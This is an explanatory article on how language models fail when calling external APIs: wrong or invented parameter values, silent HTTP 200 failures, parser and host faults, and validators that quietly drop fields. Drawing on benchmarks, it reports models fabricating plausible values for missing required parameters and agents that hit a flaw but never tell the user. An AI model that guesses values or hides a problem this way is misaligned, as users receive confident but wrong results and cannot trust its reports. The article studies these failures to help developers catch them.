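# How language models fail when they call external APIs: wrong parameters, empty results and silent errors

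## How a language model calls an API and where a call can fail

A language model produces text and cannot look up a customer record, check today's price or send an email on its own, so developers connect it to software that can. Much of that software offers an application programming interface (API), a set of addresses where other programs can send requests and get data back in a fixed format. Tool calling, also known as function calling, connects the model to the API. The developer describes one or more functions to the model. When a user's question needs one of them, the model writes a tool call, a structured message that names the function and gives its inputs. The message is usually in JSON, a text format that stores data as pairs of names and values.

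Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the model emits a request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model never executes the call itself, and it does not receive the function's code. Its information about the API comes from the developer's description, its training and the results of earlier calls.

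### One call, from question to answer

Suppose a sales manager asks an assistant to find vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The assistant has one tool, a search over a database of professional profiles. The tool is invented, but its two main fields follow a commercial people-search service that Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, tested. Its schema, the machine-readable description of what the tool accepts, might look like this:

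```json
{
  "name": "search_people",
  "description": "Search professional profiles.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "seniority": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Job level, e.g. director"
      },
      "employees_range": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Company headcount as minimum,maximum"
      },
      "employment": {
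        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["current", "past"],
        "description": "Whether the person still holds the job"
      }
    },
    "required": ["seniority"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The tool has three parameters, the named fields that a function accepts. An argument is the value given to a parameter in a call. All three parameters take text strings, `seniority` is required, and the last line of the schema forbids any unlisted field.

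Only `employment` has an enum, a complete list of legal values. Software can enforce an enum by checking the value against the list, so it can detect that a call with `"employment": "former"` breaks the schema. The rules for the other two parameters are in their descriptions. One description gives a single example of a job level, so the caller has to guess the rest, and the other explains the range format. Li and colleagues point out that automatic checks can't enforce rules written this way, and only the caller can act on them.

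Schemas of this kind often come from documentation written for human programmers. Many web APIs are described in OpenAPI, a standard format that lists each address, its inputs and its possible responses. In *A Framework for Testing and Adapting REST APIs as LLM Tools*, Bandlamudi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2025) automatically convert each operation in such a description into a tool, copying over the parameter types and descriptions. Anything vague in the original description stays vague in the tool unless someone adds detail.

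The application sends the schema to the model along with the manager's question. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's API inserts function definitions into the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, so the model takes in the schema as more text. It then generates the call:

```json
{
  "name": "search_people",
  "arguments": {
    "seniority": "vp",
    "employees_range": "51,200",
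    "employment": "current"
  }
}
```

The model translated "vice presidents" into `vp` and "51 to 200" into `51,200`. It also inferred `current`, which is reasonable because the manager presumably wants people who still have the job.

At this point the call is still a string of characters. A parser turns it into structured data and reports an error if a bracket or quotation mark is missing. A validator then compares the data with the schema. Here it confirms that `seniority` is present, that the values are strings, that `employment` is one of the two allowed values and that the call contains no extra fields. It would also accept `vice_president` or any other string as a job level. Some providers also apply the schema earlier, through constrained decoding, which stops the model from generating text that would violate it. The validator can run inside the application, in a gateway in front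 of the API or on the API's own server. Some systems have several validators, while others have none.

Ordinary code then turns the call into a request in HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use too. Bandlamudi and colleagues describe the mapping: each argument goes into the path of the web address, into the query string after the question mark, or into the body of the request. Login credentials come from a configuration file, so the model has no part in them. For the people search, the result is:

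```http
GET /v1/people?seniority=vp&employees_range=51%2C200&employment=current HTTP/1.1
Host: api.people-search.example
Authorization: Bearer [secret key]
```

(`%2C` encodes a comma in a web address.) The API provider's server interprets each filter, runs a database query and replies. This is the first step that tests whether `vp` means anything.

```http
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json

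{
  "total": 1284,
  "people": [
    {"name": "Ana Ferreira", "title": "VP Sales", "company": "Quillstone"},
    {"name": "Tomas Lind", "title": "VP Finance", "company": "Marrow & Pike"}
  ]
}
```

The 200 in the first line is the status code. The JSON underneath is the payload, the content the tool returns. The application passes the payload to the model, which writes the answer: "There are 1,284 current vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The first two are Ana Ferreira at Quillstone and Tomas Lind at Marrow & Pike."

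The model took the words "with 51 to 200 employees" in that answer from the question. No record in the payload contains a headcount. If the server had ignored the size filter, the payload would have had the same form, so the model could have written the same sentence with a larger number.

The software that carries messages back and forth is called the agent loop, and a language model that runs inside one is an agent. In Anthropic's version, the application checks why the model stopped writing. If it stopped to use a tool, the application runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model stops for some other reason, usually because it has written a final answer. The loop does not check whether that answer is right. After an empty result, an agent might try a different spelling, pick another tool or finish.

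### Publishing tools through the Model Context Protocol

A company that wants many assistants to use its API needs a common way to describe its tools, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is now widely used for this. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024, and since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's developer kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026. The MCP documentation lists 2026-07-28 as the current version, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives March 30, 2027 as the target date for the next one.

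MCP standardises the messages an assistant sends to get the available schemas (`tools/list`) and to use a tool (`tools/call`). In the people-search example, an MCP server would receive the assistant's JSON call and send the HTTP request to the API.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification chapter on tools, requires servers to validate all inputs and supply a valid schema for every tool, but it does not require them to list the legal values of each parameter. A publisher can therefore follow the specification and still declare `seniority` as a plain string. The specification's sample weather tool declares `location` as a string with the description "City name or zip code", and an enum of every city would be impractical. A provider could, however, list job levels in one line.

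### What a status code reports

Every HTTP response includes a three-digit status code, and the first digit gives its class. In IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Status Code Registry*, the official list, codes that start with 2 mean that the server "successfully received, understood, and accepted" the request. Codes that start with 4 mean that the problem is in the request, which has bad syntax or which the server cannot fulfil. Codes that start with 5 mean that the server failed to fulfil a request that looked valid.

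The provider's developers decide which code their server returns, so a 200 means only that the server handled the request without reaching any condition they had marked as an error. The word "understood" overstates this, because the server has no access to the manager's question. If the developers decided that the server should skip values it does not recognise, it skips them and returns a 200. The commercial server that Li and colleagues tested treated some badly formatted values this way. A search that matches nobody also correctly returns a 200, because the search worked.

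Besides the HTTP code, the payload can contain its own status field, such as `"status": "ok"`. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two kinds of error. Protocol errors cover unknown tools, malformed requests and server errors. Tool execution errors cover API failures and invalid inputs, and they arrive inside an otherwise normal result with `isError` set to true. The specification recommends that applications show tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself, but only permits them to show it protocol errors. *Errors*, an MCP guide for programmers, goes further and describes a protocol error as one the model never sees.

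With so many layers, an error report may not reach the model. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes a similar field, `is_error`, but the developer's application has to set it. Suppose the people-search server crashes and returns a 500, and the tool's code catches the error and passes on an empty list without the flag. The model then receives the same result as if no vice president had matched.

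### Where the call can go wrong

The stages of the people search differ in who is placed to notice a mistake and in whether any software raises an alarm.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Who could notice | Signal, if any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing values | The model picks `vice_president` where the server expects `vp` | The model, if the schema lists the legal values; a user who sees the call before it runs | None |
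| Writing the call | The model drops a bracket or misspells a parameter name | The parser or the validator, a moment later | None until one of them runs |
| Parsing and validating | A value breaks a rule that only the description states, and the call passes | A developer who compares the call with the documentation | An error for broken syntax, a missing required field or a value outside an enum; none for rules in prose |
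| The server's interpretation | The server does not recognise a value, or ignores a filter | The API provider, from its own logs | A 4xx code if the server rejects the call, 5xx if it breaks down, 200 if it carries on |
| The payload | Records are missing, out of date, cut off or about the wrong companies | Application code that checks the payload; the model as it reads | Usually none, unless the application checks the payload against rules of its own |
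| The answer | The model states something that the payload does not support | A user who knows the subject; a reviewer with the payload to hand | None |

A mistake made in one row often shows up in another. For example, the model chooses `vice_president` at the start. If the schema had an enum for job levels, the validator would reject the call and could list the allowed values in its error message. Without an enum, a strict server would return a 400, but a lenient one would search for a job level that no profile has and return a 200 with a total of zero. The assistant might then tell the manager that no such vice presidents exist. How much harm the same mistake does therefore depends on how the API provider designed the schema and the server.

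Checks on the payload have a similar limit. MCP lets a publisher add an output schema, which describes the form of the results, and recommends that applications check results against it. This catches a missing `company` field or a number where text should be, but not a wrong result in the correct form, such as a real vice president at a company of 9,000 people.

### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure produces an explicit signal, such as an error message, an HTTP error code, a timeout or an `isError` flag. In a silent failure, there is no such signal and the call appears to succeed, but the result is wrong, incomplete or an answer to a different question. A failure counts as loud if the software receives the signal, even if the user is never told about it.

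This distinction follows the one between signalled and unsignalled failures in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026). The paper also defines failure relative to the query. For a query *q* and a payload *z*, *V<sub>q</sub>(z)* = 1 if the payload contains valid and usable data for that query, and 0 if it does not. The paper's unsignalled cases are payloads with visible defects, such as an empty, redacted or truncated value, but its definition also covers payloads that look normal and don't answer the query. For example, a list of vice presidents at companies of every size is a good payload for someone who asked for vice presidents, but a failed one for the sales manager. The payload alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the call succeeded.

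Ordinary error dashboards miss silent failures because an error count rises only when some code recognises an error. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter in the company's handbook on running large services, describes monitoring as collecting and displaying quantities such as query counts, error counts and processing times. If the people-search server ignores the size filter, the request count goes up by one, the response time looks normal and the error count does not change. Automatic retries and alerts usually depend on the same signals, so they do not start either.

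Engineers knew about the problem well before language models began to call APIs. Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* separates explicit errors, such as an HTTP 500, from implicit ones, such as a 200 with the wrong content, and warns that the two can need very different monitoring. A program can count 500s without knowing what the service is for. To count ignored size filters, it would need the range the manager asked for and the headcount of every company in the results, but the payload does not contain the headcounts. The API provider never sees the conversation in which the manager gave the range. The assistant's developer can see the conversation but does not know what the server did with the filter.

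An error count can also mislead by rising after a change that helps the agent. Suppose the model writes the range as `51-200`, with a hyphen, and the provider changes its server to reject that format instead of ignoring it. The dashboard will show more errors, but the agent now has a reason to try again with a comma.

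## How wrong values get into the parameters

In the people search, the manager's question contained none of the three arguments in the form the API needed. The model had to work out each one, and a call can fit the schema even when one of them is wrong.

### Five ways to arrive at a value

A model can copy a value from the request, take it from an earlier tool result, convert something into the format the API wants, leave the field out so that a default applies, or infer the value. Suppose the sales manager, who works in New York, writes on Wednesday, December 30, 2026: "Book a 30-minute call with Ana Ferreira next Friday at 3 p.m. to discuss the renewal." The assistant has another invented tool, and a correct call might be:

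```json
{
  "name": "book_call",
  "arguments": {
    "person_id": "prs_48213",
    "topic": "the renewal",
    "start": "2027-01-08T20:00:00Z",
    "duration_seconds": 1800
  }
}
```

Models get parameter values wrong even when they only have to copy them from the user's request. *ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a test of tool-calling errors, gives the example of a user who wanted jokes in the food category. GPT-3.5 set the category to `workplace`.

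The ID comes from the earlier search, assuming each record in the result included one. If the model drops a digit, the server will probably report that no such person exists. If it takes the ID from the next record, Tomas Lind gets the invitation and no software reports an error. *NESTOOLS* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much harder it was for the models of the time to use values from earlier results. It used F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls for both wrong and missing values. GPT-3.5 scored 59 on arguments in general and 44 on those that had to come from another tool's output. GPT-4o scored 77 and 71.

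To work out the start time, the model needs the manager's time zone and today's date, which it knows only if the application supplies it. It also has to decide whether "next Friday" means January 1 or January 8. A model that assumes the wrong year could write `2026-01-08T20:00:00Z`, which is well-formed but almost a year in the past. A duration of `30` is a whole number, as the schema requires, but it books a call of half a minute because the field is in seconds.

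The call leaves out the optional field `send_invitation`, which defaults to true. That is fine here, but if the manager had added "don't invite her yet", the same omission would have sent the email. Kokane and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem in Code-Llama-13B and two other open models, which tended to leave optional arguments for sorting or limiting results at their defaults.

The model sensibly inferred `current` in the people search, but it can also infer a filter the user doesn't want. Suppose the manager next asks about directors at companies of any size, and the model keeps `"employees_range": "51,200"` from the previous question. The list that comes back will be too short but look complete. Validating the call against the schema won't catch the error, because `"51,200"` is a legal value, just as `current` is.

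Real calls often mix these routes. In an example from *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a user reports slow database queries and asks for performance curves from 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. To make the correct call, the model must take the database's ID from an earlier lookup, turn the user's description of the curves into three metric names, and convert the window to Coordinated Universal Time, where it begins at 19:00 the previous day. If the model skips the conversion, it requests a valid window that is eight hours too late, and the curves it gets back may show a healthy database.

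### Names for the errors

Researchers have classified these mistakes in several ways. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) derives five categories from the behaviour of ToolLLaMA, an open model trained for tool use. Three annotators coded the model's errors and revised the categories until their chance-corrected agreement exceeded 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. The examples in the table come from the invented people search.

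| Category | Meaning | Example | Nearest type in Kokane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The call lacks a parameter the task needs | No `employees_range`, although the manager gave a size | Incorrect argument value, if the parameter is required |
| Redundant information | The call sets a real parameter the user never mentioned | A size filter left over from an earlier question | No type of its own |
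| Hallucinated name | The model invents a parameter | `company_size` | Incorrect argument name |
| Task deviation | The value does not match the request | `director` for vice presidents | Incorrect argument value |
| Specification mismatch | The value breaks the documented type, range or format | `51-200` | Incorrect argument type, or value |

Kokane and colleagues list seven error types, but only three concern arguments. The other four cover too few calls, repeated calls, invented function names and output in an invalid format. Their category for wrong values also includes required arguments that the model left out. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) instead counts an omitted argument as an error in the parameter's key, along with irrelevant extra arguments. The same omission is therefore a value error in one paper and a key error in the other, so readers can't safely compare the papers' error rates by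 category name. The inconsistency extends beyond these papers. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, listed every error category in 27 papers on agents and ended up with more than sixty.

For someone running an API, the five categories differ mainly in whether a validator can detect them. A validator can't detect task deviation, redundant information or missing optional fields, because the call contains no record of what the user wanted.

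### What happens when the inputs change

Xiong and colleagues also tested where the errors come from. For each of four models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, ToolLLaMA-v2 and Qwen2.5-Plus), they collected 600 trajectories, each a record of an agent's steps on one task. They then altered the inputs in 15 ways, which gave 9,000 altered cases per model. Six alterations changed the tool's documentation (for example, by deleting descriptions or stating the wrong data type), four changed the user's request, and five changed what earlier tools returned. They counted any parameter error relative to the original correct trajectory as a failure.

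The table gives the percentage of cases with task deviation under five of the alterations.

| Alteration | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | ToolLLaMA-v2 | Qwen2.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value removed from the request | 58.2 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 41.7 |
| Last value removed from the request | 58.8 | 50.5 | 55.2 | 44.3 |
| Wrong data type in the documentation | 46.0 | 49.0 | 37.8 | 14.2 |
| Values in the request replaced by complicated descriptions | 27.3 | 28.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
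| Field names in tool results changed to camel case | 19.0 | 20.2 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was about 58% when a value was missing from the request and about 20% under most other alterations. Changing a field name to camel case, from `event_time` to `eventTime`, should not affect any correct answer, yet the model deviated in 19% of those cases. The results don't include a rerun of the unaltered input, so part of the 19% may be ordinary variation between runs or the result of a strict comparison with a single reference. Taking the camel-case rates as a rough floor, removing a value added about 39 percentage points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 54 for ToolLLaMA-v2.

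Those added errors were mostly invented values. When a value was removed from the request, GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate of missing information was 8% to 10%, within the range for the other alterations. That rate would have been much higher if the model had responded by leaving the field blank. Xiong and colleagues also describe the models as constructing the missing values. The invented values were seldom close to the reference text: after a removal, only 6% to 7% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's deviations closely resembled it, compared with 14% to 18% for most other alterations.

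When the documentation gave the wrong data type, all four models followed it and produced values that broke the true specification in 20% to 24% of cases. No other change raised that rate above 8%. The rate of invented parameter names stayed below 4% whatever the researchers changed, which suggests that this error depends more on the model than on its inputs.

### Measurements on newer models

The models in that experiment are now several generations old. Yu and colleagues tested models from the first half of 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on 293 calls to cloud-networking APIs. They gave each model the right tool, its schema and the results of earlier calls, so the model only had to fill in the parameter values.

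Without worked examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 got 29% of the calls entirely right and GPT-5.4 got 32%. Their F1 scores for individual fields were 77 and 76, so most calls had at least one mistake even though most fields were right. Three worked examples raised the whole-call figures to 35% and 41%. In a separate audit of seven leading models, only 2.1% of failed calls broke the schema. The rest were valid calls with wrong values, which a validator would have passed. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) describes a similar pattern on a very different task. All six models tested there produced correctly structured responses in nearly every case, but they differed in whether they understood the request and filled in the right arguments.

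Cloud networking is a hard case, and an exact match with one reference answer is a strict standard. On xLAM, another collection of test calls, Claude Opus 4.7 got 82% entirely right under the same rules. The difference has a lot to do with how the parameters are nested and how they depend on each other. Some of the networking calls need a value inside a list inside an object inside another list. Others have fields that depend on each other. For example, `NextHopId` is required only when `NextHopType` is `RouterInterface`, and public schemas usually state such rules in prose, if at all. Yu and colleagues graded each call's difficulty by these features. After some training on the task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got 85% of the easiest calls right and none of the hardest, though the easiest group had only 20 calls.

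Many wrong values may be predictable before the model writes them. Researchers trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-8B's internal activations just before it wrote each value, to predict whether the value would be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect value at random, the classifier rated the correct one as more likely to be right 98.6% of the time. This fell to 77% on a different set of APIs, so a developer would have to train a new classifier for each domain.

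### Asking and guessing

When a request omits a required value, the model can ask for it or make one up. In the people-search schema, for example, `seniority` is required, but the manager might ask for people at companies with 51 to 200 employees without giving a job level. Constrained decoding does not help and may make the problem worse, because once the model has begun the call, it has to write some string in the required field.

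Asking the user for a missing value matters most when the assistant can't recover it another way and a wrong value would change the outcome. Sometimes another tool can supply the value, and Xiong and colleagues saw agents use one to do so. Sometimes the request still contained the removed information in another form. For example, deleting the code "ja" from "Japanese language (ja)" did no damage. An assistant that checks every detail with the user is also tiresome.

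Older models tended to make up plausible values for missing parameters when instructions were unclear, according to Albayaydh and colleagues' summary of the NoisyToolBench test. The test's creators attribute this to the way language models learn, by predicting the next piece of text.

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, compared the probabilities that models assigned to four responses to a request: calling the tool, asking a follow-up question, saying they could not help, and answering directly. Some requests were originally complete, but the researchers had deleted the information for one required parameter. For others, a call was correct or no available tool could help. None of the eight existing models they evaluated chose correctly more than 51% of the time overall, and bigger models were not reliably better. Qwen 2.5 scored 49% with both 3 billion and 72 billion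 weights. When a follow-up question was the right response, the models often made the call anyway.

An 8-billion-weight model trained on ordinary tool-calling examples scored 49%. Adding examples of asking and declining to its training data raised the score to 68%, but its accuracy on a standard test of ordinary calls fell from 62% to 58%. Preference training, which shows a model a good and a bad response to the same request, raised the score to 70% and kept accuracy on ordinary calls at about 62%. With a 4-billion-weight model, preference training recovered only part of the lost accuracy. The 49%, 68% and 70% scores cover the whole test, so they do not isolate missing parameters.

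The mix of training examples may also help explain why models guess. Ross and colleagues suspect that public training sets contain many examples of calling a tool and very few of holding back. Changing the mix moved the score by 19 points, even though that stage of training still works by predicting text, so next-word prediction is probably not the whole explanation. The mix seems the more useful explanation, at least for a developer who can change it.

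Models from 2026 ask more often, but not consistently. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task is complete and the other has a single flaw that should make the agent stop and either refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. Across 17 models, the average success rate was 80.6% on the complete tasks and 59.1% on the flawed ones.

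Missing parameters were one of eight kinds of flaw. Among tasks that each model had completed in their intact form, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped correctly on 76% of the versions with a parameter missing, Claude Opus 4.7 on 73%, GPT-5.5 on 71% and Gemini 3 Flash on 37%. Not all the failures were guesses, because an agent also failed if it took no harmful action but never told the user what was wrong. This happened in 18% of the flawed tasks across the whole benchmark. Each kind of flaw has only 30 to 39 pairs of intact and flawed tasks, so small gaps between models mean little.

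Liu and colleagues found no sign that agents are more careful when a call would send an email or move money than when it only looks something up. Agents stopped correctly in 58.5% of the flawed tasks that involved changing something and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. A developer who wants more caution before an irreversible call therefore has to build it in. Instructions in the prompt may not be enough, because in earlier question-answering research cited by Liu and colleagues, prompting alone did not teach models when to hold back.

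In the healthcare study, results within one application depended heavily on the choice of model. Of 34 requests with a required argument missing, the six models each handled between 17 and 31 correctly. The study describes two coherent strategies. A cautious model asks when a request is ambiguous, so it fails to complete some requests it could have handled. A more forward model picks the most likely meaning, which helps on clear requests but hurts on ambiguous ones. Gemma MoE, the strongest model on requests where caution helps, scored 87% when the context was contradictory, and the next best model scored 60%.

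### Wording and language

Even when a request is complete, rewording it can change the arguments the model supplies. When Xiong and colleagues replaced plain values with complicated descriptions, task deviation was 8 to 16 percentage points above the camel-case floor, depending on the model. Adding distracting details that resembled the real values had a smaller effect, at most about 5 points.

*Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) reports a related weakness in two very small models, with 600 million and 1 billion weights, that call computer-security tools. The user's writing style affected the smaller model's calls more than the larger one's. In both models, a mention of something that looked like input for a tool was nearly enough to trigger a call, whatever the sentence asked for. On general security questions that needed no tool, the smaller model called one 65% of the time and the larger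 one 33%. Models this size are useful on phones and other local devices, but the figures are weak evidence about leading models.

There is less evidence on whether the language of a request affects parameter errors. Xiong and colleagues worked mainly in English and name this as a limitation. Yu and colleagues used cloud-networking instructions in Chinese but did not compare the same requests in two languages, so their experiment can't show whether language contributed to the low scores.

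A model may send wrong values when the user writes in a different language from the one the server expects. If a manager writing in Portuguese asks for "diretores" (directors), the model has to translate that word into the job level the server expects but leave the names of people and companies unchanged. A model that copies everything will send `diretor`, and one that translates everything may change a company's name. An enum would catch the untranslated job level but not the changed company name, because that field has to be free text. A team that serves users in several languages can check for both errors by sending the same request in each language and comparing the arguments, most of which should be identical.

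### How small error rates add up

A model can be right about nearly every argument and still get many calls wrong. If each argument is correct with probability *p*, and errors are independent of each other, the probability that all *n* arguments are correct is *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 98% accuracy:

- 5 arguments are all correct 90% of the time;
- 10 arguments, 82%;
- 30 arguments, 55%.

Thirty arguments could belong to one large nested call or to six calls with five arguments each. A single wrong argument makes the whole call wrong, so one error would leave no correct calls in the first case and five in the second. This helps to explain how Claude Opus 4.7 could get most fields right on the networking APIs but fewer than a third of the calls.

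Independence is only an approximation, though, because errors often share a cause. A model that misreads "next Friday" will get both the start and the end of a meeting wrong, and a wrong ID from one call can spoil every later call that uses it. Xiong and colleagues found more than one type of error in over half of their failed cases. Errors spoil fewer calls when they cluster in the same ones. If each call has thirty arguments and each argument is correct 98% of the time on average, the share of entirely correct calls can be anywhere from 40% to 98%. It is 98% if all the errors fall in the same 2% of calls, and 40% if no two errors share a call, since they then spoil 60% of calls.

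Arguments also differ in difficulty. A model might always get 29 of a call's 30 arguments right but get the last one, a date in another time zone, right only 40% of the time. Its accuracy per argument would still average 98%, but only 40% of its calls would be correct. Asking the user to confirm the date would fix nearly all of the incorrect calls.

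## Malformed calls, rejected calls and retries

A call can work and still send the server a wrong value. Other calls fail earlier, because the model's text does not produce a call or produces a different one from the one intended.

### From text to a tool call

Before a model responds, software uses a chat template to turn the conversation into one long string. The template is a small program supplied with the model that puts markers around each message and around the list of tools. The model is trained to write its calls in a matching format, typically an opening marker, the function's name, the arguments in JSON and a closing marker. A parser looks for those markers and extracts the call. Formats differ between model families, so a parser written for one model may miss the calls in another model's output.

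Customers of a commercial API usually receive calls as structured data, but anyone who runs an open-weight model also has to set up a parser to extract calls from the model's text. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) describes how two tools handle parsing. vLLM, a program for serving such models, uses a configured parser that is often specific to one model. The agent library smolagents accepts structured calls from the provider if there are any, and otherwise parses the text itself.

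OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many model hosts, checks the returned calls against the customer's schemas. The table applies the categories from OpenRouter's documentation page *Auto Exacto* to the people search.

| Fault | Example | Counts towards the error rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | `{"seniority": "vp"` with no closing brace | Yes |
| Unknown or missing name | A call to `find_people` | Yes |
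| Schema mismatch | `"employment": "former"` | Yes |
| Truncated arguments | The output hits its length limit after `"employees_ra` | No, if nothing follows the cut-off call |
| Call left as text | `search_people` and its arguments appear in the reply | No, but OpenRouter records it separately |

A call left as text is the easiest of these to miss. The model appears to have stopped without calling a tool, so the application treats the text as the final answer and may show the sales manager a line of code. OpenRouter looks for such calls only in the first 1,024 characters of a reply, and only when the reply begins with a tool's name. It also calculates the error rate only from requests where the model finished with a tool call. A host whose parser missed half the calls could therefore have an error rate of zero.

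### One model on many hosts

An engineer writing in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a test set of 4,000 requests. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 valid tool calls on this set. The same model on vLLM made 218. The engineer found three causes:

- The chat template had an option that adds the marker for the start of the model's turn. vLLM discarded the option because the template's code did not declare it by name. The prompt stopped after the user's message, and the model often carried on in plain text.
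- Some earlier messages had an empty text field. vLLM converted the empty string into a list, and the template printed the list into the prompt, brackets included.
- The parser expected call IDs such as `functions.search:2`. When the conversation contained IDs in another style, the model sometimes imitated them and wrote `search:2`. The parser then crashed and threw away a valid call.

None of these faults was in the model's weights. After Moonshot corrected the template, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325. In some of the remaining errors, the model called tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were not offered in the current request. Moonshot's service uses constrained decoding to prevent these calls, but vLLM did not do so at the time.

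Moonshot has used the same kind of test to compare commercial hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* measures how many of a host's calls fit the schema and how well the host agrees with Moonshot's service about when to call a tool. These are some of the results for one version of Kimi K2 on November 15, 2025:

| Host or serving program | Tool calls | Calls that fit the schema | Agreement on when to call (F1) |
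|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80 or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5 |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6 |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | 80 or more |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73.1% | 80 or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | 80 or more |

Together and three other hosts scored between 72% and 73%, close to the scores of the serving programs vLLM and SGLang on their own. These hosts may have been running such programs without constrained decoding, which Moonshot advises hosts to add. Groq's calls were all well formed, but it made fewer and often differed from Moonshot on when to make one. Moonshot competes with these hosts and uses its own output as the reference, so a mismatch does not prove a host was wrong. Even Moonshot's own service gave matching results only 84% of the time, on average, across repeat runs of the test.

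A host's score on one model is a poor predictor of its score on another. On the same day, DeepInfra scored 100% on this version and 87% on Kimi K2 Thinking.

Oliva (2026), in the OpenRouter blog post *Auto Exacto*, reports that error rates fell after the company began steering requests away from unreliable hosts. The rate fell from about 8% to about 1% for two open-weight models, GLM-5 and GLM-4.7, and from 5.6% to 3.5% for gpt-oss-120b. This was a before-and-after comparison over about two days, by a company that sells the routing, but the large drop for the GLM models is hard to attribute to chance. Oliva traced tool-call problems more often to parsers than to quantization (storing weights at lower precision to save memory), which many developers blame, and found no measurable effect of quantization alone.

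Sampling settings matter as well. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduces a broader version of the test, attributes a significant share of the odd benchmark scores users reported to wrong settings. Red Hat warns that a model update can slightly change how the model formats its calls, and that an agent that worked before may then stop calling tools without any obvious error in the logs.

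### Software that alters the call

Some parsers try to salvage broken output. Gorelik (2026), in *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero*, describes how this went wrong at Loud Camel, a service that helps academics promote their research. One Sunday in May 2026, a user's daily scan scored about two dozen items and found none relevant.

In fact, the model had reached its length limit in the middle of a string. The parser's repair routine collected every name and value it could find, at any depth, and put them into one flat object. Suppose the model had been writing this:

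```json
{"req_17": {"score": 8, "reason": "Cites the sa
```

A repair of that kind might return `{"score": 8}`, which is valid JSON but is missing the request ID. The next piece of code found no request IDs and gave every item the default score of zero. Over the next three days, the same fault appeared in two other parts of the system, and no alarm went off.

Gorelik recommends two checks. The parser should return only complete outer-level items, or nothing, and the code that uses the result should confirm that the keys are request IDs before it defaults to zero. Neither check needs a model, so both can run in ordinary software tests.

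A simpler repair could do similar damage in the people search. If the output breaks off at `{"seniority": "vp", "employees_ra`, a routine that deletes the unfinished field and adds a closing brace produces `{"seniority": "vp"}`. That call passes validation because `seniority` is the only required parameter, and the manager gets vice presidents at companies of every size. Rejecting the truncated call and generating it again would have taken a few seconds.

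Validators can also remove fields. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (Zhe, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for small models in which the validator drops any parameter name it does not recognise. If the model writes `company_size` instead of `employees_range`, the search runs without a size filter. Many servers also ignore unknown parameters. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five endpoints, four ignored it.

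Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026), in *QMUL_AK at AISA-ArabicFC*, tested a validator that removes undeclared fields, empty values and values outside an enum from the output of a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for Arabic tool calls. The validator changed one of 545 outputs, and the share of calls with exactly the right arguments stayed at 89.2%. Since this cleaning didn't improve accuracy, rejecting a bad field seems safer than deleting it, at least when the field is a filter.

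After validation, an adapter turns the call into an action. In the people search, this is the code that builds the HTTP request. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 open-source applications in which an agent operates a web browser, desktop or phone. In ten of them, the adapter changed what a parameter meant. One replaced a requested scroll of 200 pixels with 500. Another passed on a placeholder instead of a CAPTCHA's text, and a third expanded a short search query into irrelevant text. In each case the model's call was valid, so a developer who logged only the model's output would have seen nothing wrong.

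A more common problem, found in 25 of the 40 applications, was a parser or tool list that did not match the model's output. One program crashed on `x=331 y=79` because it expected a comma between the coordinates. Mature commercial products may do better, since the researchers began with bug reports and most of the projects were less than a year old.

### Constrained decoding, token by token

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. In constrained decoding, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text may come next. Before each pick, it uses its current position in the grammar to block every token that would break the rules.

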